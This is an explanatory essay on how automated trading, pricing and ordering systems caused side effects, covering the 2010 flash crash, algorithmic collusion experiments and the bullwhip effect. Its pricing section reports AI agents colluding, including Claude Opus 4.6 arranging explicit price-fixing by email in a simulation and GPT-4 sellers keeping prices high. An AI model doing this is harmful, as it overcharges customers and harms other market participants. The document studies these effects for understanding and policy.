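On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices were already down more than 4% when they fell another 5–6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. The official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, which staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the regulator of American futures markets. Many of the almost 8,000 shares and funds that traded that day fell by 5%, 10% or even 15%. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices over 60% higher or lower than moments earlier, some at a penny a share or less.

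The regulators' account begins at 2.32 p.m. with a fund company's decision to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it held against a further fall. Mother Jones (2010) identified the company as Waddell & Reed Financial, of Kansas. An E-Mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies, so a firm that has sold one gains when the index falls.

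Anyone selling that much has to spread the sale out, or the price will collapse. The right speed depends on how many contracts other people are willing to buy and keep at close to the current price, which no trader can observe directly. The company's program used trading volume as a stand-in. Its target was to sell 9% as many contracts as were traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or how quickly the sale finished. This rule is reasonable on an ordinary day, because a busy market usually has plenty of buyers.

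On 6 May it failed in the following way:

1. The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. Other buyers were investors who wanted the contracts, and arbitrageurs who bought futures and sold shares, which carried the selling into the stock market.
2. High-frequency traders rarely hold more than three or four thousand contracts between them. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they had built up a net holding of about 3,300, and between 2.41 and 2.44 they sold about 2,000 to reduce it.
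3. In the same few minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, over a third of the total volume, because they were constantly buying and reselling.
4. Since volume had risen, 9% of it was a larger number. The program sold faster, although the market had not yet absorbed its earlier sales. The price fell by about 3% in four minutes.
5. As lasting buyers became scarce, the high-frequency traders passed the same contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds, starting at 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than before.

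In those 14 seconds, those traders bought or sold about 135 contracts for every one they added to their holdings, and all of these trades counted equally towards volume.

A small invented model makes the feedback easier to see. Suppose other people trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells changes hands m more times among fast traders before somebody keeps it. If the program sells s contracts in one minute, total volume is 10,000 + (1 + m)s, and in the next minute it sells 9% of that. Its sales settle at the rate

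s = 900/(1 − 0.09(1 + m)).

| Resales of each contract, m | Contracts sold per minute | Minutes to sell 75,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 989 | 76 |
| 2 | 1,233 | 61 |
| 5 | 1,957 | 38 |
| 8 | 4,737 | 16 |

With 11 or more resales there is no steady rate, and the program sells faster every minute until it runs out of contracts. The rule and the number of people who want to own the contracts are the same in every row. The real market was messier, because other investors were also selling heavily and their trades added to the volume.

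At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. The rebound began with this pause, according to slides the SEC (2010) prepared for a meeting later that month. The program kept selling until about 2:51, by which time prices were rising fast. It had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45, so it sold more than half of them after the worst of the fall in prices.

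Two of Manheim and Garrabrant's categories apply here. The failure was extremal because volume and buying capacity had moved together in calm markets but stopped doing so under stress. It was also causal because the program's own sales added to the volume that determined how fast it sold. The regulators recognised the first problem, warning that high volume is not a reliable sign that a market can absorb large sales, especially when prices are volatile.

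The company could have sold differently. It had made one other sale of at least this size in the previous 12 months, when it combined manual trading with several programs that took account of price, time and volume. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours to sell, while the whole sale on 6 May took about 20 minutes.

### The dispute over the cause

CME Group, which runs the exchange where E-Minis trade, denied that the sales had caused the crash. In a response that *CME Questions SEC-CFTC Flash Crash Conclusions* (2010) reproduces in part, it called them legitimate hedging for a $75 billion portfolio. The sales made up 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume and less than 9% of the volume during the period of the sale. CME added that market sentiment was evident well before the orders arrived.

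The percentages are a weak defence because they compare the sale with volume, the same unreliable measure the program used. The regulators looked at net positions instead, and found that the sale was the largest change in any trader's daily position since the start of the year. Between 2.32 and 2.45, investors who were cutting their holdings sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while those adding to theirs bought about 50,000. The gap was at least 30,000, and the program had sold about 35,000. The program's sales were therefore large relative to lasting demand, but subtracting them from the gap doesn't prove that the market would have held without them, because other traders were reacting to them.

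In a June 2010 survey, over 80% of American retail advisers said that "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading" was a main contributor to the volatility on 6 May. Kirilenko and colleagues quote the survey in *The Flash Crash* and use the exchange's detailed trading records to test whether high-frequency traders were to blame. They found that these traders did not cause the crash and traded that day much as they had on the previous three, with small holdings and high volume. In *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, Aldridge (2026) summarises their work as showing that high-frequency traders amplified the crash but did not trigger it.

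If anything, that finding means the event was harder to foresee. Testing a fast trader's software on 5 May would not have revealed a problem, because the software did nothing unusual even on 6 May. Holding small positions and reselling quickly was harmless until another program treated the resales as demand.

In April 2015, American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader based in west London, with spoofing, which means placing orders to mislead other traders and intending to cancel them. They alleged that his sell orders had contributed to the imbalance in the E-Mini market on 6 May 2010, and in 2016 he pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud. But the authorities also accused him of spoofing on many days when no crash followed. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin, who reconstructed the order book in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, thought it highly unlikely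 that his spoofing caused the crash, and attributed it to the large sale combined with that afternoon's market conditions.

If Sarao's orders mattered, part of the damage came from adversarial behaviour that the fund company could not have seen. The company would still have been safer with a price limit, which works whether fraud, panic or the company's own program is driving prices down.

### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

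The formulas that sold shares as prices fell in 1987 were called portfolio insurance. They were meant to stop a fund's value from falling below a chosen floor. A fund could have bought options for this protection, but the insurers imitated an option by trading.

One simple version holds three dollars of shares for every dollar by which the fund exceeds its floor. Suppose a fund is worth $100 million and its floor is $80 million. The cushion is $20 million, so the fund holds $60 million in shares and the rest in cash. If shares fall by 10%, the fund loses $6 million and the cushion shrinks to $14 million. The fund's shares are now worth $54 million, but the rule allows only $42 million, so the fund has to sell $12 million of them into a falling market.

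This works well for one fund. The calculation assumes that a buyer will take the $12 million at roughly the current price, and normally one will. But the formula doesn't account for how many other funds use the same rule. They all have to sell after the same fall, and the current price is then a poor guide to the price any of them will get.

The presidential task force on the crash, led by Nicholas Brady, found that portfolio insurers' formulas called for sales of at least $12 billion after shares fell by about 10% from Wednesday 14 October to Friday 16 October 1987. By Friday evening the insurers had sold less than $4 billion. Much of the rest was still to come when the market opened on Monday, and other traders who knew this had a reason to sell first. The Dow Jones index fell by 22.6% that day.

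At least one economist had seen the danger. In August 1987, two months before the crash, Sanford Grossman circulated a paper on investors who imitate options instead of buying them. When investors buy real options, the price rises, and others can judge from it how many people want protection. Imitation options have no market price, so nobody can tell how much selling a fall in share prices will set off, and investors who might have bought the shares don't set money aside to do so. Grossman still could not have said when a crash would come or how large it would be.

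It is still uncertain how much portfolio insurance contributed to the crash. Richard Roll compared stock markets around the world and found that most fell steeply that month, including in countries where hardly anyone used portfolio insurance. Something else must have started the fall in those countries, although portfolio insurance could still have made the New York fall worse.

### The quantitative funds in August 2007

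In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds that used statistical models to choose shares lost large sums. The broad American market rose on the Tuesday and Wednesday while the funds were losing money, which made the losses very hard to understand at the time.

Outsiders couldn't see what the funds held, so Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo built a stand-in for *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* Their simulated strategy buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and bets against those that did better. The weight on share i is

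w = −(r − r̄)/N,

where r is yesterday's return on the share, r̄ the average return across all shares, and N the number of shares. If the average share rose by 1%, the strategy bets against one that rose by 3% and puts an equal amount into one that fell by 1%. It profits when prices that moved apart come back together, and a general rise or fall in the market makes little difference.

These were its returns that week, with the returns of a version that borrowed to make its bets four times as large:

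| Date in August 2007 | Simulated return | Return with bets four times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.6% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.3% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.4% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.7% |

Khandani and Lo considered the version with borrowed money because the strategy's simulated average return fell from 1.38% a day in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, as money poured into strategies of this kind. A fund that wanted to keep its old profits had to borrow more each year, much as Hall expects firms to do if they all adopt the same AI trader.

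In "What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?", Khandani and Lo proposed that one or more large funds had closed out a portfolio in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage investments. This pushed down the prices of shares that similar funds owned and pushed up the prices of shares those funds had bet against. The similar funds then lost money and cut their own positions, which moved the same prices further.

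Friday's rebound fits this unwinding hypothesis well. If the models had simply misvalued the shares, there would be little reason for prices to snap back once the selling stopped. But the evidence is indirect, because Khandani and Lo had no records of the funds' trades, and they presented their account as a hypothesis. In a later paper, they used data on individual transactions and found signs of the selling on 1 August and again on the morning of Monday 6 August, before the worst losses.

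A fund's model could estimate the risk of each share from its past prices, but those prices contained little information about how many rivals now held the same shares with borrowed money. A firm cannot measure this kind of correlation with its rivals by studying its own system. Suppliers were ruined in the grocery chain's case, but most of the known losses in August 2007 fell on the funds and their clients, much as drivers who all take the same short cut delay each other.

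### Knight Capital in 2012

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large American share-trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC's enforcement order describes a botched software update, although people sometimes cite the loss as a case of an algorithm pursuing the wrong goal.

Knight had written new code for the program that sent its customers' orders to the exchanges. A technician copied the code to seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using years earlier, and the update reused the signal that had once switched it on. When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders without stopping, because Knight had since moved the code that stopped the function once an order was complete. The firm made more than four million trades from 212 customer orders.

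Power Peg's trades lost money, the measure Knight cared about most, so this was the same kind of fault as the bug that orders 24 times too many tins. Power Peg was not raising a score at the expense of something its designers had forgotten to count.

Knight's staff did not detect the fault in time, although an internal system sent 97 emails that referred to the error before the market opened. The firm had not set these emails up as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading went wrong, the engineers guessed at the cause and removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made the problem worse. A firm can misunderstand even a simple program that isn't optimising anything, so a large unexplained loss is poor evidence on its own that an objective was badly chosen.

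### How far learned models trade today

British regulators have looked at whether AI systems now do the kind of trading that went wrong in these cases. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee dated 1 April, Breeden (2026) wrote that financial firms had not yet adopted more advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk. She expected the risks to grow, "potentially rapidly", because firms intended to use more of it. By more advanced AI she meant generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out sequences of actions on its own, so her statement doesn't cover older statistical models of the kind that the funds used in 2007.

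In her June speech, Breeden warned that trading firms' mostly low-risk use of autonomous AI could change quickly. She also doubted that people could realistically approve everything an agent does.

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published survey results in October 2026. Of 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), which cautions that the figure isn't strictly comparable with the 75% recorded in 2024 and describes only the firms that took part. More detailed answers came from 105 of them. Business Quarter breaks down their use of agents:

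| Type of agent | Share of firms reporting it |
|---|---|
| Supports decisions that people control | 80% |
| Takes actions within set restrictions | 46% |
| Acts with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Acts with broad autonomy | 2% |

If all 105 firms answered this question, the last row represents about two firms. The survey covers financial services in general, and an agent in the table may be answering customers' questions or checking documents, so the percentages are weak evidence about trading.

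That November, the Financial Policy Committee still found only limited use of agentic AI in systemically important functions, according to Business Quarter. The committee also thought that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even when each one worked as intended. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), which included the assessment, the committee wrote that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to align and control both single agents and groups of them.

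The same report says that hedge funds in many government bond markets are borrowing heavily to pursue similar strategies, a danger that would have been familiar in 2007. Market contacts told the Bank that funds cutting their positions had contributed to a rise in French borrowing costs. The report does not attribute this to AI, but learned models would be entering markets where firms already crowd into the same trades.

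### What was missing in each case

The flash crash passes the first two tests, with a qualification. The program tracked a target of 9% and did not search for the highest possible score, so it was more a rule built on a proxy than an optimiser. The harm fell on other investors and on the price, both of which the rule left out. The main thing missing was foresight. Nobody seems to have predicted that resales among fast traders would speed the program up, although the company had used price limits before and could have used them again. The price fall was detected within minutes, but explaining it took much longer. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) came out on 18 May and the full account on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. People still disagree about how much the sale contributed to the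 crash.

Portfolio insurance also meets both tests. Its formulas used the current price in place of the price a fund would get when it sold, and the selling hurt shareholders who had never bought the protection. An economist had foreseen the mechanism, so the failure was in judging its size. No insurer could tell in advance how much the others still had to sell. Although the mechanism is well explained, it is unclear how much it contributed to the crash.

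The August 2007 losses meet the first test but only partly meet the second, because the funds bore so much of the harm. The funds noticed their losses at once but could not tell that rivals' sales were causing them, so they could not tell whether to sell or wait. A fund that sold on Thursday would have missed Friday's rebound. The unwinding hypothesis, which attributes the losses to those sales, is a good explanation, but it is inferred.

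Knight Capital fails the first test. Its staff did not foresee the fault or act on the warnings, but investigators later explained it completely.

The three proxy cases best support the view that harm comes from systems acting together, since each formula would have done far less damage in a market where nobody else was selling or reselling. They also give some support to the view that the harm is ordinary and avoidable. The fund company in 2010 could have protected itself without knowing anything about high-frequency traders, because an instruction to stop selling below a certain price would have halted its program. The portfolio insurers of 1987 had no such easy remedy, because their formula was designed to sell as the price fell.

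## Do learning algorithms raise prices without being told to?

In the four market accidents, people wrote the rules that caused the damage. Pricing software is a better test of whether a system with only a profit goal can find a harmful strategy that nobody wrote. Economists let learning programs compete in simulated markets and check whether they settle into tacit collusion, in which rivals keep prices or profits above the competitive level without any agreement. The extra money customers pay is a side effect, because each program is scored only on its owner's profit.

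### How Q-learning works

Most of these experiments use Q-learning. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each action. In a pricing experiment, the situation is usually the set of prices that all sellers charged last period, and the action is the price to charge now. Each cell holds an estimate, Q, of the total future profit from taking that action in that situation. After each period, the program updates the cell it has just used:

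new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit just earned + δ × best Q in the new situation).

α is the weight on new experience, and δ is the weight on next period's profit relative to this period's. Suppose α is 0.1, δ is 0.95 and the cell holds 6,000. The seller earns 337 and arrives in a situation where the best cell holds 6,200. The new evidence is 337 + 0.95 × 6,200 = 6,227, so the cell's estimate rises to about 6,023.

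The program usually takes the action with the highest Q, but sometimes picks one at random to learn about the others. In most experiments, these random choices become rarer over time. Although the table contains no description of rivals or customers, the program can learn that a price cut leads to a worse situation next period, because the formula includes the best Q in that situation.

### Two sellers and a forced price cut

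Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had Q-learning programs sell competing products. In the main version there were two sellers, each product cost 1 to make, and each seller chose among 15 prices. Their demand formula gives the following profits per period, scaled to 1,000 potential customers:

| Prices | Seller A's profit | Seller B's profit |
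|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price, 1.47 | 223 | 223 |
| Both charge the monopoly price, 1.92 | 337 | 337 |
| A cuts to 1.66 while B stays at 1.92 | 412 | 201 |

Neither seller can gain by changing its price alone when both charge the competitive price. At the monopoly price, either can gain 75 for one period by undercutting the other. If both then charge the competitive price for the next period, the seller that undercut loses 114, or about 108 after discounting with δ = 0.95. That loss exceeds the gain of 75, so even one period of retaliation makes undercutting unprofitable.

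The programs typically captured 70–90% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits. To find out why, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained program to cut its price for one period. The other cut its price too, and then both gradually returned to high prices. Nobody had programmed either the retaliation or the return. The effect was weaker with three or four sellers but did not disappear.

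These programs' only objective is profit. Since 2020, however, a firm that lets a learning program set its prices has been able to foresee in general terms that they might rise, because the experiment is well known.

### Traders who learn to hold back

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether trading programs would do something similar. (This is a working paper, which the *American Economic Review* had asked Dou and colleagues to revise and resubmit by July 2025.) Their simulated market has four kinds of participant:

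- Speculators know what an asset is really worth. Q-learning programs play this part, and there are two of them in the main version.
- Noise traders buy and sell at random.
- Information-insensitive investors ignore news about the asset's value and buy more when the price is low.
- A market maker sets the price, trying to keep it close to the true value without having to hold too much of the asset.

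Each period brings a new asset, and a speculator earns the difference between its value and its price on every share bought. Buying raises the price, so each speculator's purchases reduce the other's profit. Suppose a share is worth $12 more than its starting price, and each share they buy raises the price by one cent. If both buy 400 shares, the price rises by $8 and each earns $1,600. This is the competitive outcome, since neither can do better by changing only its own order. If both buy 300, the price rises by $6 and each earns $1,800. But if one buys 450 while the other buys 300, the first earns $2,025 and the second earns $1,350.

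Here, colluding means trading less. This makes the price less informative, because it moves only halfway to the share's value instead of two-thirds of the way.

The programs learned to compete less aggressively in a wide range of markets. In markets with little noise and many information-insensitive investors, they captured about 75% of the possible gain from collusion, raising their profits about 10% above the competitive level.

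### Punishment and "artificial stupidity"

In that quiet market, the last price reflected how aggressively everyone had traded. The programs traded gently after moderate price movements and aggressively after large ones. Dou and colleagues tested this by adding unexpected orders. An order equal to 0.25% of a speculator's typical order caused no reaction on average. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all triggered similarly aggressive trading, which had largely faded one period later. The extra profits vanished when the researchers hid past prices from the programs, which is strong evidence that retaliation was sustaining those profits.

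The programs did not reason about one another, however. Early in training, aggressive trading earned the most against rivals who were acting at random, so all the programs adopted it. Competition then reduced their profits, and their estimates for aggressive trading fell. Eventually, gentle trading had the higher estimate after a moderate price movement. When all the programs traded gently there, prices kept moving moderately, which reinforced the pattern. After a large movement, aggressive trading still had the higher estimate, so the apparent threat was just a difference between rows in each program's table of estimates.

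When there was a lot of noise, or there were few information-insensitive investors, the programs could learn little about their rivals' trading from past prices. When Dou and colleagues forced one program to trade aggressively, the other did not respond. Both programs still earned more than they would have under competition, because they shared a learning bias, which the researchers call "artificial stupidity".

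The bias comes from responding differently to good and bad luck, like the "hot stove effect" among Anand and colleagues' Q-learning investors. If noise traders happen to buy just as a program places a large order, the price jumps and the program loses heavily. It then stops placing large orders, so it gets no further results to show that the loss was bad luck. After good luck it repeats the order, and later results correct its estimate of what large orders earn. A single program with the bias would lose some profit, but when both have it, each benefits because the other avoids large orders.

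| | Punishment | Shared learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| Where it arises | Little noise and many information-insensitive investors | Much noise, or few such investors |
| Response when one program trades harder | Both trade aggressively next period | None |
| Effect of more noise | Weakens collusion | Strengthens collusion |
| Effect of valuing future profit more | Strengthens collusion | Very little |
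| Effect of more speculators | Weakens collusion | Weakens collusion |

As Goldstein told Fortune (2025), the programs in both cases end up trading less aggressively, and "in the long run, it's good for them".

The speculators profit at other traders' expense. Under either mechanism, more collusion made the market less liquid, prices less informative and mispricing worse. In the quiet market, each speculator earned about 54 per period, and information-insensitive investors lost about 108. In a noisy market, the speculators earned about the same, but those investors lost 88 and noise traders lost 20. In an earlier draft under the same title, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024) point out the paradox that punishment depends on informative prices, but the collusion it supports makes prices less informative.

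Removing harmful strategies one by one would not eliminate the shared bias, because the bias does not depend on any such strategy. A firm that tested its program would see only cautious trading. Dou and colleagues warn that limiting programs' memory or complexity could prevent punishment but make the bias worse.

### Planning agents and paper wealth

The same three economists have since studied programs that plan ahead, in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, dates the paper to 2025, and Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) publicised it in October. The paper adds trend-following investors, who buy because a price has been rising, and arbitrageurs with limited means to correct the price.

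When an asset's value rises, the planning programs buy together and push the price above that value. Trend followers then buy too, and the programs profit by selling as the price returns to the asset's value. Goldstein's slides describe the fall as a "crash-like reversal". The simpler Q-learning programs did not produce this pattern, so in this case the stronger optimiser found a more damaging strategy.

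Goldstein considers such experiments quite credible as a guide to real markets, because AI agents, unlike human volunteers, have no information about whether they are in a laboratory. That removes one source of doubt, but a real market also contains rival programs with other designs and people who might notice the pattern and trade against it.

Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Handshake*, prove a related result that requires neither punishment nor planning. In their model, one learner controls how strongly trades move the price, and the other decides how much to trade. Each tries to increase its wealth, measured as cash plus the market value of its shares. A learner's expected gain in one period is

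κ × P × I,

where P is the price, I is the number of shares it holds, and κ is the expected proportion by which trading moves the price. If both hold shares, both gain from a higher κ. Under certain conditions, separate learning takes them to strategies that push the price further and further above its fundamental value.

Market value is a poor proxy here. The total cash in the model never changes, so the extra wealth exists only on paper. The model also rules out short selling, so nobody can profit by betting that the price will fall.

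### Whether high prices show collusion or failed learning

A program that charges a high price whatever its rival does has failed to learn, rather than learned to collude, and a better program could undercut it. *The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) shows how easily sellers can reach high prices this way. The programs it studies choose between a high and a low price and track only the average profit from each. They have no information about a rival's price, or even its existence, so they cannot retaliate.

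Suppose two sellers each earn 0.6 when both charge the high price and 0.3 when both charge the low one. If their prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 1 and the other earns nothing. Each seller therefore earns more by charging the low price, whatever the other does. But two identical programs with no randomness make the same choice every time, so neither ever undercuts the other. Each earns 0.6 from the high price and 0.3 from the low one, and so settles on the high price.

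The programs don't need to make the same choice every time. If a rival makes the same choice with probability s, the high price appears to earn 0.6s and the low price 0.3s + (1 − s), so the high price looks better once s is above about 0.77.

Douglas and colleagues prove that identical pricing programs always settle on high prices if they make no random choices. Programs whose random choices fade out over time sometimes settle on high prices, and programs that keep choosing at random at a steady rate never do in the long run. Continuing to choose at random costs a firm money, so firms have a reason to avoid this last design, even though it is the safest.

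This is a good reason not to infer threats from high prices alone, but customers pay the same amount either way. It also casts doubt on some economists' proposal to forbid pricing programs from responding to rivals' prices, because these programs already could not respond to them. A firm could not predict the outcome by studying only its own program, because the outcome depends on how often the rival's program happens to make the same choice.

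In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion", arguing that it means a secret agreement and so cannot occur without agreement or intent. He has a point about the word, since Dou and colleagues concede that their learning bias may not count as collusion in Calvano and colleagues' terminology. The claim in Brown's title is harder to accept, at least for the simulated market, where competing speculators with the same information would trade more and prices would be more accurate.

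### How long the learning takes

Calvano and colleagues' programs needed roughly a million periods to settle. If sellers changed prices once an hour, that would take more than a century. Dou and colleagues' programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods, which at one period a second would take between eight months and almost 1,600 years.

Firms can shorten the learning period by training programs in simulated markets, which Dou and colleagues say hedge funds often do. But a program that has learned to cooperate with simulated rivals may not cooperate with real ones.

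Sellers can also use faster methods. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) tested soft actor-critic learning in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. This method uses neural networks, so what it learns about one price also changes its estimates for similar prices. It can also explore more when it is less certain what to do. Frick's sellers could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, or about six years if prices are set hourly.

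Frick then forced one seller at a time to make the price change that would earn it the most in a single period. This was unprofitable overall in 36% of tests, and Frick interprets these as cases where high prices were each seller's best response to the other. The figure is weaker evidence than it seems, since it was already 41% after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive, probably because there was little to gain by undercutting. Average profits at the end were only about 30% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, compared with about 40% for sellers who pick prices at random.

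Frick therefore answers much of the objection about time, but shows that fast learning is unreliable. Where undercutting was profitable, it typically raised profits by only hundredths of a percent, so a real firm might never notice the opportunity. Another method, proximal policy optimisation, captured more than 80% of the possible gain in about 5,000 periods, or seven months of hourly prices. It did so by charging high prices whatever its rival did, with no punishment to deter undercutting.

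### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues studied these stations in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). They had no list of the stations that used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in a station's behaviour, such as how often it changed its prices and how quickly it responded to rivals.

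In the published version, margins rose after adoption only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted the software. According to Frick's summary, margins rose by almost a third where nearby competitors also adopted, and did not change significantly when a station adopted alone. The increase developed gradually over a couple of years.

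The result for lone adopters is the most informative, because software that merely forecast demand better should have benefited a station that adopted it alone. The delay is also consistent with the programs, or the people who set them up, gradually learning that price cuts are unprofitable.

But the study cannot show whether the software learned to retaliate or followed a rule written by people, such as quickly matching any price cut. Frick notes that human sellers have taken a similar time to learn to collude. Some stations may also be misclassified, because the study inferred which ones had adopted the software. The study is therefore good evidence that competition weakened when rivals adopted pricing software, but not that the software learned a strategy that nobody had programmed.

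### RealPage and the law

In August 2024 the US Department of Justice and eight states sued RealPage, an American company whose software recommends rents to landlords. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private data about their leases, which the software used to recommend rents to all of them. RealPage denied wrongdoing.

If the allegations are true, people designed a product that used rivals' data and landlords chose to supply it, so no program had to discover how to weaken competition. RealPage would then fit the view that firms know about side effects better than the view that learning systems surprise them. The flow of data doesn't show what RealPage's designers expected to happen to rents.

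American antitrust law generally requires evidence of an agreement or intentional coordination, as Douglas and colleagues explain. A design that pools private data can provide such evidence, but using the same software isn't enough by itself. In August 2025, a federal appeals court ruled that competing Las Vegas hotels did not break the law merely by independently licensing the same pricing software.

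In November 2025, the Justice Department proposed a settlement under which RealPage would stop using competing landlords' current private data to recommend rents. It could use private data to train its models only if the data were at least a year old. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. New York has since banned landlords from using software that coordinates rents, and a California law that took effect in January 2026 restricts pricing algorithms that competitors share.

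These measures focus on shared software and data. They don't clearly cover two firms whose separate programs have learned from public prices to keep prices high. Dou and colleagues say current law largely doesn't address this kind of collusion.

### Language models as sellers

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, replaced Q-learning programs with sellers based on GPT-4, in a market similar to Calvano and colleagues'. Each period, a seller received recent prices, its own results and notes it had written to itself. The researchers prompted it to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Within a few hundred periods, the sellers were charging more than the competitive price.

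Small changes to the prompt affected prices. One version included a reminder not to undermine profitability, while another included a note that lower prices usually sell more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were higher with the first. Sellers given the first version also wrote more in their notes about avoiding price wars.

The objection about training time mostly doesn't apply to these sellers, because their training covered a great deal about business before they set any prices. That training also makes them weaker evidence that a system can invent a harmful strategy, since the text probably included many explanations of why firms avoid price wars.

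Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has language models run competing vending-machine businesses in a simulation. In February 2026 it reported that Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, had persuaded its competitors to charge matching prices. The prompt had told the model to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance after a year. The agents agreed on prices by email, so this was explicit price-fixing rather than tacit collusion. Anyone who read the emails could see the agreement, but two Q-learning traders that have stopped placing large orders leave no messages to read.

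## Supply chains, warehouses and delivery: what efficiency targets left out

Firms in a supply chain affect one another through their orders, and a supplier may see little of its customers' business beyond those orders. The best-documented side effects in this area come from formulas, human planners and managers. Learned models now make some of the same decisions, but there is much less evidence about how they affect suppliers and staff.

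### The bullwhip effect

Executives at Procter & Gamble noticed that customers bought Pampers nappies at a fairly constant rate, but shops' orders to wholesalers varied more, and wholesalers' orders to the company varied even more than that. The executives called this the bullwhip effect.

Students have played the beer game, a classroom exercise that grew out of Jay Forrester's work on feedback in industry, since the 1960s. Four players run a shop, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and each week they decide how much beer to order. Only the shop sees what customers buy, and a shipment typically takes two weeks to arrive. The players try to minimise the chain's total cost of spare stock and late orders. In a 1989 study of the game, John Sterman attributed the swings in orders to people misjudging delayed feedback. Many players forget about beer already on its way, so they order it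 again.

The swings don't require human error, however. Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, calculated how much a sensible ordering formula amplifies them, and their book chapter *The Bullwhip Effect* sets out the derivation. In the simplest version, a shop does three things every day:

1. It averages its sales over the past p days.
2. It multiplies that average by L, the number of days a delivery takes. The result is its target for stock on the shelf and on the way.
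3. It orders enough to replace the latest day's sales, plus or minus any change in the target.

Suppose L is 4, p is 8, and the shop normally sells 100 cases a day. One day it sells 108. The average rises by 1 and the target by 4, so the shop orders 112, which is 12 above normal even though sales rose by only 8. Eight days later the busy day drops out of the average, the target falls by 4, and the shop orders 96. If a wholesaler and a distributor apply the same formula to the orders they receive, the shop's increase of 12 becomes 18 in the wholesaler's order and 27 in the distributor's.

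In general, the order is (1 + L/p) times the latest sales, minus L/p times the sales p days earlier. If sales on different days are independent, the variances of these two parts add up:

variance of orders ÷ variance of sales = (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p².

With L = 4 and p = 8, the ratio is at least 2.5. A shop that also adjusts its safety stock after each forecasting error will order more erratically, which raises the ratio. Over three stages the ratio is at least 2.5³, or about 15.6, so a typical swing in orders is about four times as large as a typical swing in sales.

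The formula assumes that a shop can return unwanted stock at no cost, although Chen and colleagues found in simulations that this made little difference. The amplification is smaller if busy days tend to follow busy days.

With a delivery time of four days at every stage, the ratios are:

| Days in the average, p | One stage | Three stages, each seeing only the orders it receives | Three stages, all seeing customers' purchases |
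|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.0 | 125 | 25 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 15.6 | 8.5 |
| 16 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| 32 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

Averaging demand over a longer period makes orders steadier but slower to reflect a real change in demand. Sharing sales data reduces the bullwhip effect because the increase in order variability then depends on the sum of the stages' delivery times, whereas without sharing, the ratios by which each stage amplifies variability multiply. Some of the effect remains even if every stage uses the same data and formula. According to *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue found in 2006 that sharing stock information among people playing the beer game also reduced the effect without eliminating it.

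A more elaborate forecast can make orders vary more. If a shop estimates a trend in sales that have none, its orders fluctuate more than they would with the simpler version of the same method, because it has to estimate one more quantity from noisy data.

Ordering in large batches is another cause, so the invented grocery chain's move to daily deliveries has one good side effect. Its supplier now receives steady orders instead of one large order a week, though the supplier still has to pay for the extra lorry trips.

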